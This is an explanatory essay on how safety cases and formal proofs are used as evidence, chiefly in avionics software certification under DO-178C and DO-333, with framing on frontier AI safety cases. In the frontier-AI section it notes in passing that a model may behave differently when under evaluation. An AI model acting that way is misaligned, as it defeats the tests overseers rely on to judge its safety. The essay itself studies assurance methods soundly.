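# The role of formal verification evidence in safety cases for frontier AI

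## What is a safety case, and what is a formal proof about software?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have needed one for decades. Formal verification, which developed separately in computer science, means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Civil aviation rules allow a manufacturer to offer such a proof about flight software in place of some tests. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Its developers have more recently become interested in safety cases, and researchers have named formal proofs among the evidence that an AI safety case might contain.

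### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety engineers divide a safety case into three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is anything observed or measured that supports the claim, such as test results, analyses and maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and in practice people often leave it out. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) but so little explanation of how they related to safety that the reader had to guess.

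Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through the example of a pump that delivers controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A design document specifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as low as is reasonably practicable. The hazard log, the maker's running list of ways the pump could hurt someone, has entries for low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The argument splits the top claim into one claim for each hazard, then keeps splitting those claims until a test report or an analysis can support each one directly.

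Hawkins then challenges the argument. The pump that leaves the factory may differ from the design document, patients may ignore the user's guide, and the hazard log may be incomplete. The log is in fact incomplete, because earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions to their materials and nobody had recorded them. The remedy is to add a new entry to the log and a fourth claim to the argument. Without these, the top claim would have lacked support even if the evidence on the other three hazards had been perfect. Hawkins calls a challenge a rebuttal if it brings evidence that a claim is false, such as the record of a failure that the claim had ruled out. An undercutting challenge questions whether the support offered for a claim actually supports it.

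British nuclear engineers adopted safety cases after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. When an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended them for the offshore industry too. Within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, according to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, though the fall may have had several causes. Early safety cases were narratives about the plant. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, and the engineers found no good way to fit a computer into such a narrative, so they decided to require an explicit argument as well.

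A safety case doesn't work if its writers look only for evidence that the system is safe. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when one crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, but the official report, which Hawkins quotes, found the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

### Why researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case leaves the choice of safety methods to the developer, who knows most about the model, and makes the developer explain why those methods are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that experts do not know which precise measures reliably reduce the risk, and that a rule written today may not fit next year's models. Nobody can therefore write, with much confidence, a rule as specific as one telling boilermakers to drill rivet holes instead of punching them. Safety cases are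 expensive, but only a handful of companies build frontier models and most of them can afford it. They are also much harder for outsiders to check than compliance with a published rule, and a weak argument may get past a reviewer who has to rely on judgement. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could turn good practice into fixed rules once the frontier has moved on and people understand the older systems better.

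Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, defined as a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The supporting argument, called an inability argument, is that the model is not capable enough to cause that kind of harm even if it tries. The evidence is mostly tests of dangerous capabilities, plus reports from outside experts who have tried to elicit them. Once models have those capabilities, a developer has to argue instead that the safeguards hold or that the model will not use what it can do. Tests of behaviour then become weaker evidence, since a model may behave differently when it is under evaluation. Buhl and colleagues see a possible role here for formal verification and for research into the internal workings of models, though they describe these fields as nascent.

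Even proponents of safety cases for frontier AI admit that the idea is still at an early stage. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that nobody could yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, attribute the difficulty to the systems themselves. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a precise description of what it should do, whereas developers discover what a large AI model can do after they have trained it. Lee and colleagues still include formal methods among their seven families of evidence.

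In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety policies, but object that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the practice from safety engineering. In that field, a safety case begins with the design and lasts until decommissioning, while AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model just before release. They also point to a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is supported directly by evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, a formal proof would be no better than any other evidence.

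### What a formal proof consists of

A formal proof about software requires three things to be written down first, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia and Sadigh, 2016) lists as a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The system model can be the program's source code, if each construct in it has an exact mathematical meaning, or something more abstract. The precise statement of the property is called the specification. The usual shorthand for "the model M satisfies the property P" is M ⊨ P. The environment model, E, holds the assumptions about the world outside the system. For a device driver, an example from *Trustworthy AI* (2020), it might be a model of the surrounding operating system. Adding the environment gives E, M ⊨ P, which means that M has the property P as long as the outside world behaves as E describes. The proof is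 the chain of logical steps that establishes this statement, and today a computer finds it, checks it, or does both.

A test, by contrast, checks the program's result on one input. Take a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number, so that 5 and −5 both give 5. Computers commonly store such a number in 32 bits, which allows a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, and typical code returns it unchanged, still negative. A million random tests have about a one in 4,300 chance of including that input. An attempt to prove that the result is never negative will fail, and many tools will report the input that breaks it. A tester could try all 4.3 billion inputs, but a function of two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, which would take more than 500 years to test at a billion per second.

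The same function also shows how a proof can mislead. Suppose the engineer's model assumes that integers can be arbitrarily large, but the program runs on a computer that limits their size. The property can then be proved even though the program is wrong, because a proof covers every case only within its model.

DO-333, the aviation guidance on formal methods, recognises three families of technique. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes them based on their use in industry.

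In theorem proving, an engineer gives each function a contract, which states what must be true of the inputs and what will then be true of the outputs. A tool tries to prove from the code that the function satisfies its contract, using the rules of logic. This can establish detailed properties, but someone has to write all the contracts and often help with the harder proofs.

Model checking explores every state a model of the system can reach and checks the property in each one. It needs much less human guidance. However, the number of states multiplies as the system grows, so the tool may never finish on a large one.

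Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with safe approximations, such as "between 0 and 100" for a sensor reading, and follows them through the program. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* represents each possible execution as a curve over time. The analysis encloses all the curves in a simpler region and checks that the region contains no errors. Because the region also includes points that no execution reaches, some alarms are false.

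The families can all be used on the same system, and NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents an example of each for one flight guidance system. In aviation, an analysis must be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. False alarms are a nuisance, but engineers can tolerate them.

### What makes a formal result partial

A partial formal result is a proof that covers only some components, properties or conditions of a system. Almost every proof about a real system is partial, including the famous ones. The seL4 microkernel, for example, is the small core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which memory. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* states in plain language that the kernel's binary code implements the behaviour in its specification "and nothing more". That is an unusually strong statement, but it depends on assumptions. seL4's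 *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The code and hardware belong to the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be right for it to hold of the real system. The kernel is also only one component, so a program running on it can still do any damage that its permissions allow.

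Partial coverage of properties is easier to overlook. A proof that a program never divides by zero or reads past the end of a list does not show that its answers are right. Proofs also depend on conditions, and Moy and Ledinot give the example of the range of values that a sensor can deliver. If the sensor leaves the range that engineers assumed, the proof no longer applies. Moy and Ledinot also note that formal methods cannot find every requirement that somebody forgot to list, even though they can establish that software meets each one on the list. Better tools will not remove this limit. The allergic reactions missing from the insulin pump's hazard log were one such omission.

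In Hawkins's terms, a computer-checked proof is very hard to rebut but fairly easy to undercut. A critic will rarely find a wrong step in it, and will do better to ask whether the model matches the machine and whether safety depends on the proved property.

### Listed objectives and explicit arguments

Aviation software certification deals with such doubts without requiring a safety case. Its main standard, DO-178C, lists objectives that the applicant must show have been met, whatever method it uses. The most critical software has 71 objectives. The standard does not explain why meeting all of them makes software fit to fly.

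Rushby tried to reconstruct a small piece of the missing explanation, for the part of the standard on reviewing high-level requirements (the statements of what the software as a whole must do). He took the underlying claim to be that these requirements correctly represent the requirements on the wider aircraft system. Some objectives support that claim directly, because they require reviewers to check that nothing is missing, wrong or extra. Five others, including the objective that the requirements be verifiable, are harder to connect to it. Rushby suggested that objectives like this one raise confidence that the reviewers could compare the two sets of requirements properly, but do not establish the claim themselves. This is plausible, but an outsider can only guess at the reasoning behind the standard.

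An unstated argument can still be a good one. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements for it. His largest worry about safety cases is that a one-off case, read perhaps only by its developer and a single regulator, gets far less scrutiny than a list that a whole industry has argued over. The list works less well when an applicant wants to use a new method. The previous version of the standard allowed alternative methods, including formal ones, if the applicant explained how they met the safety objectives. That was hard to do because the standard gave no rationale for its own methods. DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333, that sets conditions for proofs.

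Safety cases have roughly the opposite strengths. Critics can see and challenge the whole argument, and a developer can bring in a new kind of evidence without waiting for a committee to approve it. However, no rule sets in advance how much that evidence should count. In avionics, a proof that satisfies the conditions meets particular objectives and lets the applicant drop particular tests. But suppose an AI developer presents a proof that the software around a model blocks all network traffic except through one monitored gateway. Even if the proof is flawless, whether it should make a regulator more confident that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe depends on what the proof leaves out, including what passes through the gateway.

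## How does avionics certification decide how much evidence is enough?

In civil aviation, how much evidence software needs depends on how bad its failure would be. The rules are in DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA completed in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C.

Engineers can measure how often a mechanical part breaks and calculate the risk to the aircraft from that. Software failures come from design mistakes rather than wear. *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes. Testing alone can't establish the rate either, because the target for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is at most one in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. DO-178C instead calls for evidence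 that the developer systematically looked for errors and removed them, and the amount of evidence required increases with the possible harm.

### Five levels

The people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system assign the software one of five design assurance levels, based on how much harm it could do if it misbehaved. The counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
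|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

A catastrophic failure could kill many people and destroy the aircraft. Of the 71 objectives at Level A, 43 concern verification, and the rest cover matters such as planning, development and version tracking. "With independence" means someone other than an item's developer has to check it, so that one person's misreading of a requirement does not end up in both the code and the test. The checker can work for the same company and report to the same manager, according to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another tool vendor.

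The biggest step is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives, many of them checks on the detailed design and the source code. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), goes through the standard level by level to reconstruct the argument behind it, and shows that the list grows much less after C. Level B adds three objectives on whether the software suits the computer it will run on, three on whether the requirements and design can be verified, and one stricter measure of testing. It also requires independence for 13 more verification objectives, which matches the rise from 8 to 21 in the table. Level A adds only two objectives, a still stricter measure of testing and a check on code that the compiler has added, but it requires independence for another 12. Holloway and Graydon classed all the differences between B and A as matters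 of confidence, meaning that the claims about the software stay the same but the applicant has to support them better.

The evidence is enough only if the safety team assigns the right level at the start. If the team assigns Level D to software that could bring down the aircraft, the developer can meet all 26 Level D objectives and still leave in errors that Level A work would probably have caught.

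### From requirements to running code

A simplified example is thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. They are dangerous in the air, so a system requirement might be that they must not deploy in flight. Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement, which defines what the software as a whole must do. In this case, it must allow deployment only if the pilot has selected it and the aircraft is on the ground. Low-level requirements are detailed enough to program from. One might be that the aircraft counts as on the ground if a switch detects weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning faster than a set speed. A programmer then writes the source code, and a compiler translates it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft.

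Errors can enter at each step. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes how applicants check each one. The paper covers the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, but DO-178C updated it without replacing its approach.

| Items compared | Question in the reverser example | Means |
|---|---|---|
| System and high-level requirements | Does the rule for the software keep the reversers shut in flight? | Review or analysis |
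| High-level and low-level requirements | Do the two sensor conditions really mean "on the ground"? | Review or analysis |
| Low-level requirements and source code | Does the code combine the conditions correctly? | Review or analysis |
| Both sets of requirements and executable code | Does the running program behave as required, even with abnormal inputs? | Test |

A review is a qualitative judgement by a person, whereas an analysis is a procedure that someone else could repeat with the same result. Only the executable code is tested. At Level D the applicant can skip the middle of the chain, and mainly has to check the high-level requirements and test the running program against them.

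The applicant also has to trace every requirement to code and all the code back to requirements. Some requirements have no parent requirement because they come from a design choice, such as how long the software waits before it accepts a reading from a flickering sensor. The standard calls these derived requirements. Developers must pass them to the aircraft's safety team, since a choice that looks harmless to a programmer may create a hazard elsewhere.

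### Testing against requirements

DO-178C requires engineers to write tests from the requirements, not the code. An engineer reads the requirement, works out what the program should do, and compares that with what it does. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that someone who writes tests by reading the code tends to treat whatever the code does as correct, and will never notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

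Tests based on requirements have the opposite weakness, because they may never touch code that no requirement asked for. Such code could do something dangerous that nobody intended. So the applicant runs the requirements-based tests and measures which parts of the code they exercised. This measurement is called structural coverage, and the standard uses three versions of it:

- Statement coverage, for Levels A to C, means that the tests have run every statement in the program at least once.
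- Decision coverage, for Levels A and B, means that every decision in the program has come out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for Level A only, means that the tests have also shown each condition within a decision to affect the outcome by itself.

In the reverser example, the decision is "A and (B or C)", where A means that the pilot has selected reverse thrust, B that there is weight on the wheels, and C that the wheels are spinning fast enough. If the code simply deploys the reversers when this is true, one test in which they deploy will run every statement. Decision coverage also needs a test in which they stay shut. But if the programmer forgot about C and wrote "A and B", the faulty program would still pass tests 1 and 2 in the table below, which together give decision coverage.

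| Test | A | B | C | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | deploy |
| 2 | false | true | false | stay shut |
| 3 | true | false | false | stay shut |
| 4 | true | false | true | deploy |

The four tests together achieve MC/DC. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome independently. The same is true of B in tests 1 and 3, and of C in tests 3 and 4. The program that ignores C now fails test 4.

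Three conditions have only eight possible combinations, so MC/DC saves few tests here. But *n* separate conditions have 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC usually needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the Level A software in five avionics units from 1995 contained roughly 20,000 logical expressions. About four in five had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

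The four tests do not catch every error. If the programmer had written "exactly one of B and C" instead of "B or C", the program would still pass, because none of the tests makes B and C true together. But it would keep the reversers shut in an ordinary landing, when there is weight on the wheels and the wheels are spinning. Tests can also miss a wrong number. For a rule that applies above an altitude of 2,500 feet, tests at 25 feet and 32,000 feet satisfy MC/DC, but a program that used 10,000 by mistake would also pass them. An engineer working from the requirements would presumably test an ordinary landing and altitudes just above and below 2,500 feet. This is why Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage measures how thorough the tests were and is not a method of testing.

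### What uncovered code reveals

When the tests leave some code unexercised, the applicant has to find out why. If the code has a requirement but no adequate test, the applicant adds a test. If it does something useful that no requirement covers, the applicant adds the requirement. It may also be dead code, which serves no purpose and should be removed, or deactivated code, which the developer has deliberately kept for another configuration of the aircraft.

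Investigating a gap in test coverage sometimes reveals a coding mistake. In one of Hayhurst and colleagues' examples, the requirement is "A and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer has typed B in place of A. The four tests written from the requirement all give the right answer, but coverage analysis shows that they have not fully exercised the logic. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should then spot the error.

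Applicants usually measure coverage on the source code, although the aircraft runs the compiled program. Hayhurst and colleagues quote an estimate that tests reaching every source statement may reach 75% or less of the compiled instructions. This is why Level A requires an extra check on compiler-added code that does not trace back to the source.

Coverage analysis, however strict, also cannot reveal a requirement that is missing from both the documents and the code, because the omission leaves no untested code to find.

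### An acceptable means, but not the only one

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the airworthiness rules for software, but an applicant who chooses it must satisfy every objective for the assigned level. EASA, the European regulator, uses the same wording in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for each product. Both documents also recognise DO-178C's companion documents, including DO-333 on formal methods and DO-330 on software tools.

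In principle, applicants have a lot of freedom. Earlier guidance from the FAA (2011) let them propose a replacement for all or part of DO-178B. In practice, it is hard to show that a replacement is equivalent because the standard does not give its rationale.

The standard fixes the objectives but lets the applicant choose the activities for meeting them. The applicant describes its methods in a plan, and the regulator typically reviews the project four times: at planning, during development, during verification and at the end. According to Rapita Systems, an applicant who changes its verification methods after the first review has to renegotiate with the regulator. A company that wants to rely on an unusual kind of evidence therefore finds out early whether the regulator is likely to accept it.

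### The record, the cost and the main criticism

The safety record that Rushby reported in 2015 looks very good. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, broadly fit his distinction between faulty software and faulty requirements, because the flight-control software was behaving as specified when it pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. EASA considers that the current development standards meet today's safety needs, though it says applicants sometimes need alternatives. But it is hard to say how much of the safety record is due to DO-178C, because the same aircraft also have backup systems, trained crews and a separate safety assessment, and no comparable fleet flies without the standard.

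There is less evidence about cost. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Those are opinions from around 2001, not measurements, and the paper attributes some of the difficulty to how little information about MC/DC was available.

Critics of the standard object that meeting its objectives is only indirect evidence of safety, because the objectives concern whether the software is correct and whether the developer followed a sound process. Software can be dangerous even when it meets its requirements. Suppose an aircraft touches down gently on a wet runway, with too little weight on its wheels to close the switch, and its tyres slide without spinning. The reverser software would keep the reversers shut, as its requirements specify, even though the pilot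 needed them.

Holloway and Graydon agree that correctness and safety differ, but they argue that in aviation correctness does lead to safety. A separate process has already studied the hazards and is supposed to have put everything needed for safety into the system requirements. If it has, software that meets those requirements is safe enough. Derived requirements go back to the same process so that it also covers design choices. They add that this dependence on a separate process is so hard to see in the text of the standard that some critics seem unaware of it.

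This is a good reply, but it answers only part of the criticism. It explains why correct software would be safe if the system requirements are good, which DO-178C does not check, but not why meeting the objectives is enough to make software correct. For example, at Level D the applicant shows that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent. Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason why those checks are enough, or why Level C needs three more. No objective directly requires the high-level or low-level requirements to be complete. The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale, but while its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, they did not agree on why. The case for the objectives therefore rests largely on expert consensus and their track record.

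Holloway and Graydon concluded that fully judging whether the evidence is adequate requires the details of a particular project, which may be why the FAA approves software only as part of specific products. They also doubted that safety assessment and software development can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions. They warned that DO-178C alone would work poorly in any field where software developers write their own requirements. Frontier AI companies are close to that position because they largely decide what their own models must and must not do.

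## When may a proof replace tests, and what then replaces test coverage?

A proof can replace some tests of flight software if it meets the conditions in DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. Under the previous standard, DO-178B, an applicant needed a special agreement with the regulator to use a proof this way.

DO-178B, published in 1992, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative method. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, explains that applicants therefore had to convince the regulator that a proof deserved any credit, while many of the standard's objectives referred explicitly to tests. One user complained to the standards bodies that there was "no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project". Airbus did get credit for proofs on its A380 airliner, but according to Joyce, who belonged to the group that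 drafted DO-333, persuading the authorities was apparently not easy.

RTCA and EUROCAE began revising the standard in 2005 and gave formal methods to a subgroup. Its members included people from aircraft makers, tool vendors, NASA, and the American and European regulators. Joyce thinks one likely motive was growing discomfort with the limits of testing as airborne software became more complex. Cost mattered too, since Moy and Ledinot report that verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of a project's development work. In *Formal Methods and DO 178C*, Cofer (2012) describes the revision committee's strategy as neither raising nor lowering the bar.

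An applicant who follows DO-333 can get credit for a proof without justifying it as an alternative method (Wagner, Cofer et al., 2017). EASA expects applicants to meet the DO-333 objectives that apply. Applicants cannot use DO-333 by itself, and the FAA wants their plans to state which objectives from which document apply to each software component. They can keep using a proof-based process from the DO-178B era only if the FAA accepted it on an earlier certified project.

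Written rules did not immediately lead to wide use. Moy (2017) reported in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, and blamed the lack of consensus on how to apply it.

### Conditions on the proof

A simple example is a function that limits the command to an aircraft's elevator, the movable surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. Other software works out the angle that the pilot is asking for, *x*, and the limiter returns the angle to send to the elevator, *y*. The requirement is that the command must lie between −25 and +25 degrees. The code might be:

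```
if (x > 25) return 25;
if (x < -25) return -25;
return x;
```

The property to prove is that −25 ≤ *y* ≤ 25 for every *x*.

DO-333 requires every notation in the analysis to have an exact syntax (the rules for what counts as a valid statement) and exact semantics (the rules for what each statement means). The semantics matter even for three lines of code. If *x* is a real number in the mathematical sense, the property is true, because every number is above 25, below −25 or between them. But flight computers often use floating-point numbers, a standard format for storing fractions. The format includes a value called NaN, short for "not a number", which is the result of dividing zero by zero. With floating-point semantics, the property is false, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. NaN therefore triggers neither of the limiter's checks, and the limiter sends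 it on to the elevator.

The method must also be sound. A tool that treated floating-point numbers as real numbers would wrongly report that the limiter is correct, so it would not be sound for this code. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) concluded from the methods chosen for one avionics verification process that a formal method for safety-critical software needs to be automated and sound, including for floating-point arithmetic.

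It is less clear how an applicant should demonstrate soundness. Joyce wondered what a regulator could accept as objective evidence of it. Cofer answered this for a cockpit display system that Rockwell Collins had analysed by citing published work showing that the underlying algorithms are sound. That is reasonable evidence for the algorithms, but a programmer can still make mistakes when implementing them. DO-333 therefore also applies the rules on tool qualification, which is the evidence a regulator wants before an applicant may rely on a tool's output without checking it by other means. Some formal tools are deliberately unsound because this makes them better at finding bugs, and engineers can still use them for that, but not for certification credit.

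The applicant must also describe and justify every assumption. The engineer could fix the limiter's proof by assuming that *x* is never NaN, but would then have to show that the software supplying *x* cannot produce it. Contradictory assumptions can also make a proof worthless without any visible sign. If the engineer mistypes a range and assumes that *x* is both above 30 and below 20, no number fits, so a sound tool can prove anything about the output, including that it is always 1,000. Cofer lists checking for false hypotheses among the supplement's aims.

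Finally, the formal statement has to be a conservative representation of the informal requirement, so that any system that satisfies the formal statement also satisfies the requirement. If the requirement sets a limit of 25 degrees, a formal limit of 24 is conservative, because a command that never exceeds 24 never exceeds 25. A formal limit of 26 is not conservative, because it allows a command of 26. A conservative statement may make the analysis pessimistic. With the limit of 24, a correct limiter that sometimes outputs 25 would fail the proof, but one that exceeds 25 could not pass it.

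Simplified models of the software have to be conservative in the same way. Joyce gives the example of a power supply with three inputs, where *x* turns the power on, *y* can also turn it on, and *z* turns it off. A model that leaves out *y* is not conservative if it always keeps the power off after *z* until *x* arrives, because in the real system *y* could turn it on. A conservative model that omits *y* must let the power come back on without *x*, but it can still support a proof that the power stays on after *x* until *z* arrives.

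No tool can fully check this condition when the original requirement is in English. In Cofer's cockpit display project, the team stored each English requirement next to its formal version, and independent reviewers compared them. Brown and colleagues, who also worked on the supplement, warn that this comparison may be difficult if the gap between the two versions is large. Joyce said it was not entirely clear what would count as an acceptable demonstration.

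### Objectives that a proof can meet

DO-178C already allows analysis to be used to check requirements, design and source code, and DO-333 counts proof as analysis. The objectives at these stages therefore stay the same, and a proof can help meet most of them. The table summarises the account by Brown and colleagues.

| Objective | What a formal method can contribute |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Proof that the output of a development step satisfies its input, if both are in formal notation |
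| Traceability | Proof that the output covers everything in the input, and that each part of the output is necessary |
| Consistency | Detection of requirements that contradict each other |
| Accuracy | A notation in which each requirement has only one meaning |
| Verifiability | A way to check "always" and "never" requirements, which a finite set of tests generally cannot settle |
| Compatibility with the target computer | Detection of conflicts with a formal description of the computer |
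| Conformance to standards | Automatic syntax checks, with human review for rules that a tool cannot check |

An applicant can use proof for a few of these objectives and conventional methods for the rest, and does not have to write every requirement in formal notation. People still have to review derived requirements, because a proof cannot show that they are correct or justified.

Proof can also help to meet the objectives that normally call for tests: that the executable code complies with its requirements and handles abnormal inputs. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that these objectives do not change when an applicant uses a proof. DO-333 adds other objectives, in a separate table, for checking the verification itself. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* lists them: four that replace structural coverage,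 one on whether the compiler has preserved what the engineers proved, and one on whether the applicant has properly defined and justified the method.

DO-333 includes a worked example, which AdaCore has rewritten in SPARK, its programming language for formal proof. The example is a function that checks whether every location in a block of memory holds an expected value. Its contract specifies what the function must report in either case. The contract and its proof give the applicant evidence for more than a dozen objectives, from the accuracy of the low-level requirements to the compliance of the executable code, though some of these objectives need additional work.

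### Why structural coverage does not apply

A proof does not run the code, so structural coverage measures such as modified condition/decision coverage do not apply to it. It also doesn't leave the kind of gap that coverage analysis looks for in a set of tests. If a tester has tried the limiter only with inputs of 10 and 30, the line that returns −25 has never run, and the coverage report will show that a test is missing. A proof for every value of *x* accounts for all three lines.

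But the applicant can't drop coverage analysis without replacing it, because it also reveals missing requirements and code that no requirement calls for. A proof of the listed requirements can succeed despite either problem, so DO-333 has four objectives to compensate.

### Complete coverage of each requirement

A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, so the remaining work is to verify the assumptions. For the limiter, the assumption is that *x* is never NaN. An engineer might find that the software supplying *x* divides the pilot's stick position by the airspeed. If the stick is centred and a broken sensor gives an airspeed of zero, the result is zero divided by zero, which is NaN. The assumption is then false, and the proof does not cover a case that could happen in flight.

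The engineer could fix this by adding a line at the top of the function:

```
if (x is NaN) return 0;
```

The range property now holds for every input without the assumption. But centring the elevator on invalid input is a derived requirement, so it has to go to the aircraft's safety team. They might prefer to keep the last valid command, for example.

According to AdaCore, the remaining assumptions in SPARK are typically statements in the code that the tool could not prove because they are too complex or involve code in another language. Engineers have to verify these by review or testing.

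### Completeness of the set of requirements

The limiter's specification is still much too weak. Consider a function with only one line:

```
return 0;
```

The limiter's output always lies between −25 and +25, so a sound tool will prove that the limiter meets its specification. But an aircraft with this limiter would not respond to any elevator command from the pilot.

Conventional testing might miss the problem too. A tester working strictly from the requirement would check only that each output was in range, and a single test would achieve full structural coverage of the one-line function. In practice, a tester would probably notice that the output never changed, but not from the coverage figures.

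DO-333's completeness check does expose it. The applicant must show that the requirements specify the required output for all input conditions, and the required input conditions for all outputs. For an input of 10, the range requirement would accept 10, 0 or −17, so it does not specify an output. The engineer has to replace it with something like this:

| Input *x* | Required output *y* |
|---|---|
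| Below −25 | −25 |
| From −25 to 25 | The same as *x* |
| Above 25 | 25 |
| NaN | 0 |

The original code with the NaN check meets this specification. A tool could show that the function that always returns 0 violates it by reporting an input of 10 as a counterexample.

Tools can do part of this check. They can prove that the cases do not overlap and together cover every possible input, and a simple text search can confirm that each case mentions each output. Moy and Ledinot say that a manual review must then complete the check. At Airbus, for instance, engineers read the contracts to make sure they specified a value for every output in every condition.

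Even a table with no gaps may omit an important input. Suppose that 25 degrees is safe at landing speed but would overload the tail at cruising speed. The table gives an output for every *x* and would pass the check, but the limiter also needs airspeed as an input. Someone who understands the aircraft has to notice this, because analyzing the listed inputs will not reveal that one is missing.

### Detection of unintended data flow

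A function can produce the right output and also do something it should not. The limiter could meet all four cases in the table and also disconnect the autopilot whenever the command reached 25 degrees. The table would not reveal this, because it specifies only *y*.

The applicant therefore has to show that the source code contains no unintended dependencies between its inputs and outputs. For the limiter, an engineer would declare that the function reads only *x* and sets only *y*. A tool can then check the declaration against the code, and would report the change to the autopilot. SPARK has a notation for such declarations, as does Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C programs. If the tool finds an undeclared dependency, the engineer either adds the missing requirement or removes the code. People still have to judge whether the declared dependencies are the ones the design needs.

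### Detection of dead or extraneous code

Extraneous code is any code that nobody can trace to a requirement, and it includes dead code that can never run. Suppose the programmer adapted the limiter from an older aircraft with a limit of 30 degrees and forgot to delete a line:

```
if (x > 25) return 25;
if (x > 30) return 30;
```

The second line never runs, since any input above 30 has already produced an output of 25. The proof succeeds with or without it.

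DO-333 asks applicants to find such code by review or non-formal analysis because, as Moy and Ledinot explain, no practical formal tool can find every instance. A sound tool for finding errors, by design, covers more executions than can happen, so it may treat an unreachable line as reachable. This is harmless when the aim is to miss no errors, but the tool will miss some dead code. At Airbus, a reviewer who had not written the code read it to look for unreachable parts. The three other checks make this easier. If the specification is complete and the tool has proved that the code meets it, code that runs should have no unspecified effect, so the reviewer mainly has to look for code that cannot run.

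Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, recalls that people involved in drafting DO-333 debated whether applicants should have to remove dead code from formally proved software. She suggests that the rule could be a false alarm, a certification objection to something that causes no problem in the real software. The leftover line in the limiter is harmless as long as it stays unreachable. But if a later programmer deleted the line above it, the aircraft would have a 30-degree limit, at least until somebody ran the proof again. The draft that Brown and colleagues describe kept the same rules on dead code for proofs as for tests.

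### If the applicant cannot show completeness

According to Brown and colleagues, an applicant who finds that the requirements are incomplete should add the missing ones. If the applicant cannot show that the requirements are complete, structural coverage analysis and the tests it measures become mandatory again. This could use up most of the savings from the proof.

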